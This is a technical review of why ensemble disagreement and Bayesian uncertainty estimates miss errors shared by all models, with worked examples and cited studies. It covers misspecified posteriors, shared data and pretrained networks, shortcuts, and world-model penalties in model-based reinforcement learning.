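$$\mathbb E(y-\hat y)^2=\sigma^2+\underbrace{\mathbb E_{D}\operatorname{Var}_\gamma(\hat y)}_{\text{procedural}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_{D}\,\mathbb E_\gamma(\hat y)}_{\text{data}}+\text{bias}^2$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the true noise, and the bias is the difference between the average prediction and the true mean. For a straight line fitted to 100 points of the curve above, the terms at $x=2$ are 0.01 for noise, zero for procedure, 0.019 for data and 13.4 for squared bias. The procedural term is zero because least squares gives the same line whatever the random seed. An ensemble of five such lines fitted to the same data would therefore show no disagreement.

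Jiménez and colleagues trained networks on 50, 100 and 500 examples from their synthetic curve with the steep, wiggly stretch. In that stretch, where they supplied few data points, the variance shrank as the datasets grew, but the networks' average prediction remained far from the curve.

Eight standard methods of estimating uncertainty had the same problem. For an ordinary deep ensemble, the average epistemic estimate fell from 0.007 with 100 examples to 0.004 with 500, while the average bias fell only from 0.147 to 0.100. The noise estimate in the steep region also stayed too high with more data, which contradicts the common advice that noise estimates can be trusted once epistemic uncertainty is low.

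With 500 examples, the average bias of the eight methods ranged from 0.085 to 0.172, a factor of two, but their average epistemic estimates ranged from 0.003 to 0.487, a factor of about 160. Two of the Bayesian methods gave the highest estimates, though their bias was in the middle of the range. The epistemic estimate depended far more on the choice of method than on the bias. But these are averages over all inputs on one artificial curve, so they don't show whether each method's estimate was higher where its bias was high.

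### When wrong models keep disagreeing

Misspecification can also preserve disagreement. Suppose the coin is fair, so that the models with heads probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 are equally far from the truth. A posterior that stayed near one half on each would be a useful warning, but it usually shifts heavily towards one of them. The excess of heads over tails is a random walk, and its typical size after 100 tosses is 10, which gives odds of $4^{10}$, or about a million to one, in favour of one model. The chance that both models still have at least 5% of the weight is 24% after 100 tosses and 2.4% after 10,000.

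Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, prove that when two models are equally close to the truth, the weight of the first in a large sample is typically close to one with probability one half, and otherwise close to zero. Two laboratories that separately tossed the same fair coin many times would each become almost certain of one model, and half of the time they would favor different models. Comparing their posteriors would then reveal a problem that neither posterior shows. Biologists had already noticed this kind of instability when using Bayesian methods to reconstruct evolutionary trees.

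In a similar example from the blog post *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* (2009), the data make the predictions worse. The measurements come from an equal mixture of two bell curves, centred on −1 and +1, and the two models in the set are the individual curves. With equal prior weights, the average prediction is exactly right before any data arrive. Afterwards the posterior swings erratically between the two curves and is near equal weights less and less often.

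To remedy this, Huggins and Miller compute the posterior on many random resamples of the data and average the results. If the resamples are suitably smaller than the dataset, two equally close models each get about half the weight, which restores the disagreement between them. This method wouldn't help with the coin whose true probability is 0.6. If 10,000 tosses include 6,000 heads, practically every resample of a few thousand tosses favours 0.8, so the averaged posterior does too.

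Grünwald and van Ommen found more persistent disagreement in ordinary regression. In their simplest experiment, the true curve is the flat line $y=0$. Half of the data points lie exactly at the origin, and the rest have inputs spread between −1 and 1 and noisy outputs around zero. The models in the set are polynomials up to degree 50, and they wrongly assume the same amount of noise everywhere. The set includes the flat line, which is the closest model to the truth and makes the best predictions. But the posterior shifted toward more complicated curves as the data increased, and it still predicted badly with 100 points.

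They explain that a mixture of very different models can assign the data a higher probability than any single model does. Updating therefore keeps the weight spread over members that contradict one another and are individually poor. In this experiment the posterior eventually recovered. In an earlier classification example by Grünwald and Langford, which has infinitely many parameters, it never does. Most of the weight stays on bad models forever, although the model with the most weight keeps changing. None of this can happen if the set already contains every mixture of its members, but for ordinary regression such a set would be impractically large.

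Grünwald and van Ommen's solution is to raise each likelihood to a power below one, so that the weights change more slowly. This greatly improved the predictions in their experiments. With the set of straight lines, however, the best result it could give is $y=1/3$, because reweighting cannot add a curve to the set.

A system that acts on its beliefs can also remain unsettled because its actions affect which data it sees. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, show that the closest model then depends on how often the agent has taken each action. Suppose an agent with the straight-line set wants small values of $y$ and can sample the left or right half of the range. If it has mostly sampled the right half, its best line slopes upwards, so it switches to the left. Once most of its data come from the left half, the line slopes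 downwards and it switches back. The agent never settles on one action, although the share of each action tends to one half. Esponda and colleagues also give examples in which the shares don't converge either.

### Would a larger set help?

Adding models to the set helps only if they differ in kind from those already there. Kato, Tax and Loog (2023) point out in *A View on Model Misspecification in Uncertainty Quantification* that ensemble members usually come from a single model class, so their disagreement does not measure the distance between that class and the truth. They give the example of a car at a fork in the road, where some drivers turn left and others turn right. If every model describes the correct direction by a single bell curve, the best fit points between the two roads, and all the models can agree on that direction.

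Adding parabolas to the set of straight lines solves the problem with $y=x^2$, because the set then contains the truth and the prediction at $x=2$ converges to 4. With 100 data points and a noise of 0.1, the posterior standard deviation there is 0.13, compared with 0.036 for the lines alone. The error is typically about 0.13 as well. The larger set's predictions disagree more but are much more accurate. The lines' predictions agreed more closely only because the set was restricted, as with the upright rectangles.

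Large neural networks can approximate practically any function, which might make them the limit of this approach. Kato and colleagues object that this ability doesn't guarantee that training will find the right function, and that the network may need an impractical number of units. Jiménez and colleagues argue that finite data can bias every network even when the class contains the truth.

The data must also cover the inputs that matter. Suppose the true curve follows $x^2$ up to $x=1$ and then stays at 1. With 10,000 points between −1 and 1, the set of parabolas still predicts 4 at $x=2$, with a standard deviation of 0.013 and an error of 3. A more flexible class would contain both the parabola and the curve that levels off, but no amount of data from that range could distinguish them. Faithful posterior samples would include both if the prior gave weight to both. Whether separately trained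 networks would disagree at $x=2$ depends on which continuations their training tends to produce.

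## What makes separately trained models wrong in the same way?

Separately trained networks usually share the same data, architecture, loss function and optimiser, even when their random starting weights differ. They may also all begin as copies of one pretrained network. Their disagreement reflects only what varied between them, so anything they share can cause an error in every prediction without making the predictions differ.

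The law of total variance makes this exact. Let $v$ stand for the ingredients that vary between members, such as the random seed, and $s$ for those they share. If one could draw both afresh many times, a prediction $f$ would have the variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(f)=\mathbb E_s\bigl[\operatorname{Var}_v(f\mid s)\bigr]+\operatorname{Var}_s\bigl(\mathbb E_v[f\mid s]\bigr)$$

An ensemble has only one $s$, so its disagreement estimates $\operatorname{Var}_v(f\mid s)$ for that $s$ and omits the second term. Suppose networks with one architecture predict a stopping distance of 2.0 m on average, networks with another predict 2.4 m on average, and predictions within each architecture vary by seed with a standard deviation of 0.05 m. An ensemble with one architecture then has a standard deviation of about 0.05 m, while a large ensemble with equal numbers of both has one of $\sqrt{0.05^2+0.2^2}\approx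 0.21$ m. Neither figure includes an error that both architectures make, for example because no braking run took place on a wet floor.

### The same data

Giving each member its own bootstrap resample varies the data, but every resample is drawn from the runs the engineers collected. Suppose the robot gains a moisture sensor, and one of its 1,000 braking runs was on a wet floor. Each resample has about a 63% chance of including that run, so on average about three of five members train on it. The chance that all five include it or all five miss it is only 11%. If the models are flexible enough to learn from a single run, they will probably disagree about wet floors. But if the 1,000 runs include no wet floors, no resample will either, and the members may all apply the dry-floor rule to wet floors.

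Jiménez and colleagues write that bootstrap estimates cannot go beyond the dataset's support, the region of inputs that the data cover. In their experiments, bootstrap ensembles also underestimated how much predictions vary between fresh datasets.

An unrecorded variable can cause an error even where data are plentiful. Suppose the operators braked from 2 m/s on wet floors and from 4 m/s on dry ones, and recorded the speed but not the floor condition. The measured stopping distances are 1.36 m from 2 m/s and 2.04 m from 4 m/s. Because each speed was tested on only one kind of floor, there is no extra scatter to reveal the missing variable, and every large resample contains the same pattern. All the members therefore predict 1.36 m for a dry floor at 2 m/s, where the true distance is 0.51 m, and 2.04 m for a wet floor at 4 m/s, where it is 5.44 m.

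Systematic errors in the labels survive resampling too. Suppose the device that measures stopping distance starts counting 0.2 m too late, and repeated stops from one speed scatter by 0.1 m. The average of resample $j$ is then

$$\bar y_j = d-0.2+\bar\varepsilon_j$$

where $d$ is the true distance and $\bar\varepsilon_j$ is the average noise in that resample. With 100 runs, the resampled averages differ from one another by only about 0.01 m, and all of them are about 0.2 m too short. Testing the models on held-out runs would not reveal the error either if the same device measured those runs.

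### The same way of generalizing

When many functions fit the data equally well, a learning method's inductive bias decides which one it learns. A small linear model shows how gradient descent can lead every seed to nearly the same function. Suppose the robot estimates its speed as $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ comes from a wheel sensor and $x_2$ from a camera. During training both readings are always correct, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Because the two inputs are equal, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step, and the difference between them stays constant. If a seed starts both weights near zero, they both end near 0.5.

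Then the robot skids at 4 m/s with its wheels locked. The camera reads 4 and the wheel sensor reads 0, so every member estimates about 2 m/s. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.01, the estimates have a standard deviation of only 0.03 m/s. A Bayesian posterior from a prior with a standard deviation of 1 for each weight would also have a mean of 2 m/s, but its standard deviation would be 2.8 m/s. As in Young's linear models, the ensemble's disagreement depends on the scale of the starting weights.

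The loss function is another shared choice. Suppose 90% of the stops from 4 m/s take 2.04 m and the other 10%, on wet floors, take 5.44 m. Members that minimise squared error all learn the mean, 2.38 m, and members that minimise absolute error all learn the median, 2.04 m. The members within each ensemble agree, but the two ensembles differ by 0.34 m.

In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) measured how much such choices matter for image classifiers. From a collection of 82 models, they compared a standard ResNet-50 with others of similar accuracy (74–78%) on ImageNet photographs. For each pair, they counted the images that only one model classified correctly. The share that both got wrong can be calculated from this count and the two models' accuracies.

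| What differs in the second model | Only one right | Both wrong | Accuracy when combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 8.5% | 19.4% | 77.3% |
| Architecture (a vision transformer) | 14.7% | 17.1% | 78.9% |
| Training objective (SimCLR) | 12.8% | 17.6% | 78.4% |
| Data and objective (ALIGN) | 23.0% | 12.5% | 83.4% |

If the errors were independent, both models would be wrong on about 6% of the images. Two networks that differ only in their seed are both wrong on more than three times that many. Even ALIGN, which learned from a separate collection of images and captions, shares twice as many errors with the ResNet as independence would imply. Some of this overlap probably comes from images that are mislabeled or hard for any model, and two models that are both wrong may predict different wrong classes. ALIGN also differs from the ResNet in its training objective, so the comparison cannot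 isolate the effect of new data.

### Shortcuts

Networks can also share an error because they all rely on the same easy feature. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) defines a shortcut as a rule that holds in the training data but fails in the real world. If nearly all the training photographs of cows show grass, a network can recognise cows by the green background. It will then miss a cow on a beach.

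According to *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann, 2025), the preference for simple rules that helps networks generalize also draws them towards shortcuts. Once the grass rule has made a network's training loss small, little gradient remains for learning the shape of a cow. The other ensemble members train on the same photographs and have the same preference, so they may well learn the grass rule too.

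But shortcuts can also increase disagreement. Wimmer and colleagues trained ensembles of three networks to sort handwritten digits into three classes: 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. In some training sets, 50%, 95% or 100% of the images had a colour that revealed the class. The test images were ordinary zeros, which belong to none of the classes. When at least 95% of the training images had the colour, the members contradicted one another with almost complete confidence on most zeros, so the mutual information was close to its maximum. Without the shortcut, complete disagreement was rare. A single coloured pixel had a weaker effect than a fully coloured image. When every training image had the pixel, the members started to agree again later in training.

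These zeros lacked the colour, so the rule the members had learned gave no clear answer, and differences between seeds could decide the prediction. An 8 in the colour of the 1–3 class would be a harder test, because members that had all learned the colour rule would agree on the wrong class. The experiment did not include such images, but Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that all the members may learn the same shortcut. Disagreement is therefore more likely when a cue is missing than when it is misleading.

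*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) offers some evidence that separately trained classifiers share shortcuts. It sorts images into groups linked to particular shortcuts and gives each image a risk score based on its group. The fifth of images with the highest risk scores differed somewhat from model to model, but the groups consistently indicated where errors were more common.

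### The same pretrained network

Many ensembles share part of the network itself. Let $\phi$ be a pretrained network that turns an image into a list of features. If training leaves $\phi$ unchanged and adds a separate final part $h_j$, called a head, for each member, the predictions are

$$f_j(x)=h_j(\phi(x))$$

If $\phi$ gives two images the same features, each member must make the same prediction for both. Suppose the robot now has a camera, but its pretrained network doesn't encode how shiny a surface is, so wet and dry floors produce identical features. Even if the engineers add many wet-floor runs to the training data, no head can learn to tell wet floors from dry ones.

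A five-member ensemble in *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) grades diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. All five members start from the same pretrained network, and their diversity comes from the random starting weights of their heads. They may therefore inherit the same shortcuts from that network. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* compared networks trained on skewed and clean data, and found that early layers contribute mostly to encoding the misleading features and later layers to forgetting the useful ones.

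Fine-tuning all the weights removes the strict limit on what the members can express, but they may still end up close together. Two networks lie in the same basin if the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* cites earlier experiments in which networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights stayed in one basin. In its own experiments, networks from one basin made the same mistakes more often than networks from different basins. Varying the pretraining seed as well is one way to separate the members, including in ensembles of reward models, which score a language model's answers.

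### Larger networks can agree more

Disagreement can also shrink because each member averages over more parts. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, first showed this with explicit averages of 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Kirsch divided the networks into equal groups, from 24 groups of one to two groups of 12, and treated each group's average prediction as one member. As the groups grew, the mutual information between them fell towards zero on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. The mutual information also became somewhat worse at separating house numbers from ordinary test images.

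The cause is simple averaging, which hides the remaining disagreement inside the groups:

$$I_{\text{all networks}}=I_{\text{between groups}}+I_{\text{within groups}}$$

Kirsch found a similar decline when the individual networks became wider. Each ensemble had ten networks with two hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits. At a width factor of 1, the layers had 64 and 32 units. The last column of the table gives the probability that a random picture of clothing has higher mutual information than a random digit.

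| Width factor | Accuracy on digits | Mutual information, digits | Mutual information, clothing | Clothing ranked above digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
| 8 | 98.5% | 0.018 | 0.162 | 0.842 |
| 128 | 98.5% | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

The widest networks had learned nothing about clothing, yet they disagreed about it less than half as much as the narrowest did. An alarm threshold chosen for narrow networks could therefore miss much of the clothing when applied to wide ones. Ranking images by disagreement still separated clothing from digits slightly better in the wide networks, because disagreement fell even faster on digits. Earlier work that Kirsch cites, however, found that wider networks became significantly worse at detecting unfamiliar images on CIFAR-10.

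Kirsch proposes that a wide network acts as an implicit ensemble, whose many units average out their differences before the output. To test this, Kirsch searched one network with a width factor of 64 for ten subsets of its weights that each classified the training digits well but overlapped as little as possible. These sub-models recovered much of the mutual information of a separately trained ensemble of the same width. This fits the hypothesis but does not prove it, because the search directly rewarded diversity. The original network's uncertainty was also better at detecting clothing than the sub-models' combined uncertainty.

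Kirsch removed the final averaging over image regions from pretrained image networks and treated each region's prediction as an ensemble member. In ResNet-type networks, disagreement among up to 49 regions often ranked which images to reject better than the original network's uncertainty did, but calibration was worse. These methods recover differences that averaging had hidden, but the sub-models still come from one network and one training run, so they can all share its errors.

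*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) shows mathematically how disagreement can shrink while the shared error stays the same. It studies networks whose hidden units keep their random starting weights, so training changes only the output weights. Each network has more hidden units than data points and fits the data exactly. Under mild conditions, the average of infinitely many such networks makes the same prediction at every input as one infinitely wide network. The variance of the finite networks' predictions is therefore the expected squared difference between a finite network's prediction and the infinitely wide network's.

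If the hidden units' outputs follow a Gaussian distribution, the variance is proportional to $1/(D-N-1)$ for $D$ hidden units and $N$ data points. With six data points, going from 200 to 2,000 units cuts the variance about tenfold. The average prediction doesn't change, so its error stays the same.

### Why a Gaussian process is more uncertain far from the data

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and its uncertainty usually does grow away from the data. This growth comes from the kernel $k(x,x')$, which sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together before any data arrive. After noise-free measurements at $N$ inputs, the variance at a new input $x$ is

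$$k(x,x)-k_N(x)^\top K^{-1}k_N(x)$$

Here $k_N(x)$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and the measured inputs, and $K$ contains the values among the measured inputs. The measured outputs do not appear in the formula.

Suppose the only measurement is at $x=1$. A common kernel is $\exp(-(x-x')^2/2\ell^2)$, where the length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly the function can change. With $\ell=1$, the standard deviation is 0.10 at $x=1.1$ and 0.99 at $x=3$. Raising $\ell$ to 10 lowers the standard deviation at $x=3$ to 0.20. The kernel $k(x,x')=xx'$ allows only straight lines through the origin, so one measurement fixes the slope and the standard deviation is zero everywhere.

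Users often choose the length scale $\ell$ by how well the model fits the measured outputs, but a good fit in one region doesn't show that the function changes equally slowly elsewhere. If speed is the only recorded input, a Gaussian process gives the same uncertainty for a wet floor as for a dry one at the same speed.

Ensembles of networks may not show even this growth. Dern and colleagues found that their networks' variance is proportional to the Gaussian process variance when the hidden units' outputs are Gaussian, but not in general. With six data points and 200 hidden ReLU units, the two variances differed substantially across the input range.

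### What each kind of ensemble varies

| Construction | What varies between members | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Starting weights, order of the data | Dataset, architecture, loss |
| Bootstrap ensemble | Resample of the data, starting weights | Data coverage, recorded variables, labelling method, architecture, loss |
| Five-fold cross-validation | Which fifth of the data is missing, usually starting weights | Data coverage, recorded variables, labelling method, architecture, loss |
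| New heads on a frozen network | Starting weights of the heads | Pretrained features, dataset, loss |
| Samples from a Gaussian process | Functions that the kernel and data allow | Kernel, dataset, recorded variables |

The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard for estimating uncertainty in deep learning, though their advantage narrows when the individual members are well calibrated. But researchers do not always build the kind of ensemble they name. nnU-Net, a widely used program for outlining organs and tumours in medical images, trains five networks by default using cross-validation, which leaves out a different part of the data for each network and tests the network on that part. Researchers often reuse these networks as an ensemble.

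*Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 studies of uncertainty in medical image segmentation. Of the ten that claimed to use deep ensembles, seven had used cross-validation. *IRSDE-Despeckle* (2026), a study of ultrasound images, names its method correctly but uses the variance among five cross-validation models to measure epistemic uncertainty. It also describes averaging as a way to counteract individual models' biases, though this works only for biases that differ between the models.

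Kirscher and colleagues then compared five networks of each kind on pelvic MRI, abdominal CT and retinal photographs. The two kinds of ensemble were about equally accurate. The deep ensembles were better calibrated, with average calibration errors of 16.7, 18.3 and 17.9 percentage points, compared with 19.3, 19.6 and 19.9 for cross-validation. They were also slightly better at identifying failed segmentations, but the difference was not statistically significant on any dataset. On two of the three datasets, the cross-validation ensembles' uncertainty was a slightly better match for where human experts disagreed.

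Kirscher and colleagues recommend deep ensembles for detecting failures and cross-validation ensembles for modelling ambiguity. Part of the difference in calibration may come from the amount of training data, since each cross-validation network learned from only 80% of the data while each deep-ensemble network learned from all of it. Both kinds of ensemble learned from outlines drawn by the same experts. If all the experts drew the edge of an organ 2 mm too far out, both ensembles would tend to reproduce that edge, and the disagreement within either would not reveal the mistake.

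## Does disagreement warn a planning agent that its world model is wrong?

The warehouse robot uses its models once for each stop. An agent that plans several steps ahead uses each prediction as the next input, so an error also changes the inputs that follow. The models disagree if the error leads to unfamiliar inputs, but agree if it leads back to familiar ones.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns a high return (the total reward over time). A model-based agent also learns a world model, which predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. A chain of these predictions is called an imagined rollout. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that search through rollouts whenever they act from agents that learn a policy from rollouts beforehand. A policy learned this way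 can keep the model's errors even if the agent no longer uses the model. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has only a fixed set of recorded data, so it cannot check a prediction by trying the action.

An agent that looks for a high predicted return tends to find actions whose outcomes the model predicts too favourably. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore warns that optimization can make a small model error dangerous, much as choosing outputs for a high score favours those that the scorer overrates.

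### A penalty for disagreement

The standard safeguard is to train an ensemble of world models and subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the ensemble is uncertain:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $r$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, $u$ is an estimate of the model's error there, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The formula comes from *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020). MOReL, a method from the same year, ends a rollout when any two members' predictions differ by more than a threshold.

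Such penalties are still in use. In *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen and Wellman (2026) apply one to agents that learn to bargain from recorded games. They note that it relies on the usual assumption that models disagree where data are scarce.

Yu and colleagues prove what the penalty must do. Let $\hat T(s,a)$ be the model's distribution over next states and $T(s,a)$ the real one. The estimate $u$ must be at least as large as the distance between them, for every state and action:

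$$u(s,a)\ \ge\ d\bigl(\hat T(s,a),T(s,a)\bigr)$$

If this holds and $\lambda$ is large enough, the real return of any policy is at least as high as its penalized return in the model. An agent that maximizes the penalized return therefore maximizes a lower bound on its real return.

The proof compares the model with reality one step at a time. Let $V(s)$ be the real return that a policy would earn from state $s$ onwards. At each state $\hat s_t$ of an imagined rollout, compare the next state that the model predicts, $\hat s_{t+1}$, with the state $s_{t+1}$ that would really follow from $\hat s_t$. The total overestimate is then

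$$\hat J-J=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t+1}\,\mathbb E\bigl[V(\hat s_{t+1})-V(s_{t+1})\bigr]$$

where $\hat J$ is the imagined return, $J$ the real return, and $\gamma$ a discount factor below one that makes later rewards count for less. A penalty that covers every term covers the whole overestimate. If rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$ and $d$ is the total variation distance, then $\lambda=\gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ is large enough. With $\gamma=0.98$ and a maximum reward of 1, that is 49.

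Disagreement need not satisfy the condition. Scaling it up enough to cover the warehouse robot's error on the wet floor would penalize the dry floor just as heavily. Excessive penalties weaken the guarantee for the learned policy, which is only that its expected return is at least that of any other policy minus twice the other policy's expected total penalty.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate they use in practice has no theoretical guarantee. It is the largest standard deviation that any one member predicts for the next state, so it doesn't directly measure disagreement between the members' average predictions. MOPO still had a higher average score than the unpenalized method it builds on for 11 of 12 sets of recorded data from simulated robots. On the twelfth, MOPO scored 23.7 and the unpenalized method scored 56.0.

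### Evidence that the warning works

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared several penalties with the models' actual errors. Their models received physical states, such as joint angles and speeds. In one test, they applied each model to data from other policies. In a harder test, they trained policies without a penalty and picked those whose imagined return most exceeded their real return. They then replayed the imagined states and actions in the simulator to find the true next states.

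The table gives rank correlations between penalty and error. The correlation is 1 when ranking the inputs by penalty gives the same order as ranking them by error, and near 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The ensemble standard deviation in the last row combines the members' disagreement with the noise they predict.

| Penalty | Cheetah, other data | Cheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other data | Hopper, exploiting policies |
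|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest difference between members (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All three penalties are informative, but for the cheetah they are less informative when a policy exploits the model, which is when the agent most needs them. Lu and colleagues also combined the ensemble standard deviation with rollouts of 20 steps, instead of MOPO's maximum of 5, and an automatically adjusted $\lambda$. This combination raised the average score by 43% over MOPO.

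Disagreement can also be used to decide when to stop a rollout while training the world model. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, trained a model of a four-legged robot on its own rollouts and cut each one short when five prediction heads disagreed too much. Compared with always predicting 32 steps ahead, this used 72% fewer rollout steps and reduced the error of 160-step predictions from 0.429 to 0.389 in normalized units. Fixing the length at eight steps saved nearly as much (66%) but raised the error to 0.458, so disagreement helped to choose when to use longer rollouts. In simulation, Zymla and colleagues also found that a disagreement penalty closed the gap between a policy's imagined and simulated returns.

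### The right order and the wrong size

A penalty on disagreement can rank errors correctly and still be far too small. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested the released version of a robotic world model that penalizes disagreement among the five members of its ensemble. Over rollouts of 100 steps, disagreement and error had a rank correlation of 0.90. Disagreement also ranked errors better than the number of steps since the start did.

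If disagreement also matched the size of the errors, about 68% of errors would be smaller than one standard deviation of the members' predictions. Over 100 steps, only 4.6% were. The share was already too low at the first step, before errors could accumulate. To raise it to 68%, Singh would have had to multiply the standard deviation by 6.6 at one step, 31 over 100 steps and 42 over 368 steps.

Part of the reason is that the members share 89% of their parameters. Another is that, after each step, the released code averages the five predictions and gives the average to every member as its next input, so their differences never build up. If each step added an independent spread with a standard deviation of 1 mm, the spread after 100 steps would be 10 mm for members that continued from their own predictions, but still 1 mm for members that restarted from the average.

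When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the share of errors within one standard deviation rose from 4.6% to 33%. In a separate comparison on only four trajectories, the share was 60% for five separate networks and 46% for ensembles with a shared network. Even with separate networks, too many errors fell outside one standard deviation, and a flaw common to all the members would have that effect.

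MOPO's condition concerns one-step errors, so the growing factor doesn't by itself break it. A larger $\lambda$ could also make up for a constant shortfall. But even if disagreement ranks the plans perfectly, the agent needs a suitable $\lambda$ to choose well. Suppose plan A has a predicted return of 10, a disagreement of 0.1 and a real return of 9. Plan B has a predicted return of 12, a disagreement of 0.2 and a real return of 7. Disagreement correctly ranks B as less reliable, but with $\lambda=1$ the penalized returns are 9.9 for A and 11.8 for B, so the agent picks B. It picks A only if $\lambda$ is above 20, and it needs real outcomes to learn that.

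Singh used ten 20-second recordings of one robot and trained no policy, so the experiment doesn't show how much the undersized penalty would worsen a policy's performance.

### How an imagined rollout returns to familiar states

The models discussed so far predict physical states. Dreamer, a widely used family of agents that learn from camera images, compresses each image into a latent state, a list of numbers that summarizes what the agent has observed. Its world model predicts the next latent state, so imagined rollouts consist entirely of latent states.

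In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether disagreement still warns of errors there. They trained Dreamer's world model with five random seeds on each of four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a hopper and a two-legged walker move. In each run, they also trained five extra networks to predict the next latent state, and measured disagreement as the difference between their predictions. To measure the physical error, they decoded the latent states into body positions and compared these with the positions the simulator produced from the same actions.

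The ten states with the lowest disagreement in each run served as familiar starting points, and the ten with the highest served as unfamiliar ones. Ten 50-step rollouts were then run from each. From the familiar starts, the physical error grew while disagreement stayed low and steady. From the unfamiliar starts, disagreement began high but quickly fell to the same low level, and the physical error kept growing.

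Some of that fall is expected, because states chosen for exceptionally high disagreement usually lead to states with less. But this doesn't explain why the error grew. When the model received a new image at every step, the error from unfamiliar starting states shrank, so the problem came from predicting without new observations.

Berger and colleagues attribute the pattern to an attractor, meaning that rollouts drift towards latent states that were common in training. The drift can hide an error as follows:

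1. The rollout starts in an unfamiliar state, and the members disagree about what comes next.
2. The world model learned to produce latent states like those in its training data, so it predicts a next state that is more familiar than the real one.
3. That prediction becomes the next input. The members have seen many similar states, so they disagree less.
4. After a few steps the rollout is among familiar states and disagreement is low, but the same actions have taken the real robot somewhere else.
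5. Many familiar states come from successful behaviour, so the model predicts rewards that the real robot doesn't earn.

In a toy example, a robot that leans by less than 15° recovers half of its lean at each step. If it leans further, it falls, and its lean grows by 20% per step. The training data contain only leans below 15°, so every model learns to multiply the lean by about 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.02 between models. The rollout starts at 20°, where the real robot falls, and uses the models' average prediction.

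| Step | Imagined lean | Real lean | Gap | Disagreement about the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20° | 20° | 0° | 0.40° |
| 1 | 10° | 24° | 14° | 0.20° |
| 2 | 5° | 28.8° | 23.8° | 0.10° |
| 3 | 2.5° | 34.6° | 32.1° | 0.05° |

Only the first prediction is wrong for its input. A robot that leans by 10° really would recover to 5°, so from step 1 onwards the members agree on predictions that are correct for their inputs, but the real robot is not in those states. Suppose each step with a lean below 15° earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.98. The imagined robot earns a return of 49 after the first step, and the real one earns nothing.

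In MOPO's formula, the whole overestimate of 49 comes from that first step, so the penalty at that step must cover it. A rule that ends a rollout as soon as disagreement exceeds 0.3° would catch this error, but one that checks only the current disagreement at step 3 would miss it. Neither rule would help much with rollouts like those from familiar starts, where physical errors built up without high disagreement at any step.

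Berger and colleagues also measured the effect on reward, using 1,000 random starting states per run. The model systematically predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator. When it received a new image at each step, its predictions were accurate. The attractor is less certain, because the evidence for it comes from two-dimensional plots of the rollouts, which Berger and colleagues describe as observations rather than definitive findings. They suspect the cause is how such models learn their latent states. If so, a better measure of uncertainty would not be enough.

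### Unfamiliar actions

Disagreement between image-based models can also stop indicating error when the agent acts in unfamiliar ways. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested five predictors of a simulated cheetah, all built on the same frozen image network. When the actions came from a policy trained for the task, disagreement and error in the predicted image features had a rank correlation of 0.678. When the actions were random, the correlation was 0.027, indistinguishable from zero. A follow-up varied the starting situation and the later actions separately, and the correlation weakened as either one moved further from the training data.

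Disagreement can be high for random actions even when the correlation among them is low. It might therefore still separate random actions from ordinary ones, but not rank the random actions by risk. A planner needs that ranking when it compares several unfamiliar plans.

The five predictors also shared an error. Vakalis changed the cheetah's actions and checked whether each predictor captured the effect on the cheetah's speed five steps later. The effect was measurable from images of the real outcome, but all five predictors shrank it towards zero. If every member of an ensemble predicts almost no effect, their disagreement about the effect is low even though they are all wrong.

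Vakalis's predictors also moved towards familiar states and away from the real trajectories, as expected if they had an attractor. But the results did not meet all the criteria that Vakalis had set in advance for an attractor, so an attractor may not explain the failure under random actions.

### Where a wrong prediction leads

Berger and colleagues compared Dreamer with an ensemble that predicted the physical state of a simulated cheetah. When the ensemble started from an unfamiliar state, its rollout became unstable, and both the error and the disagreement stayed high. Each wrong prediction took the members further from their training data, into regions where they extrapolated differently. In Dreamer, the wrong predictions led back to states on which the members had been trained.

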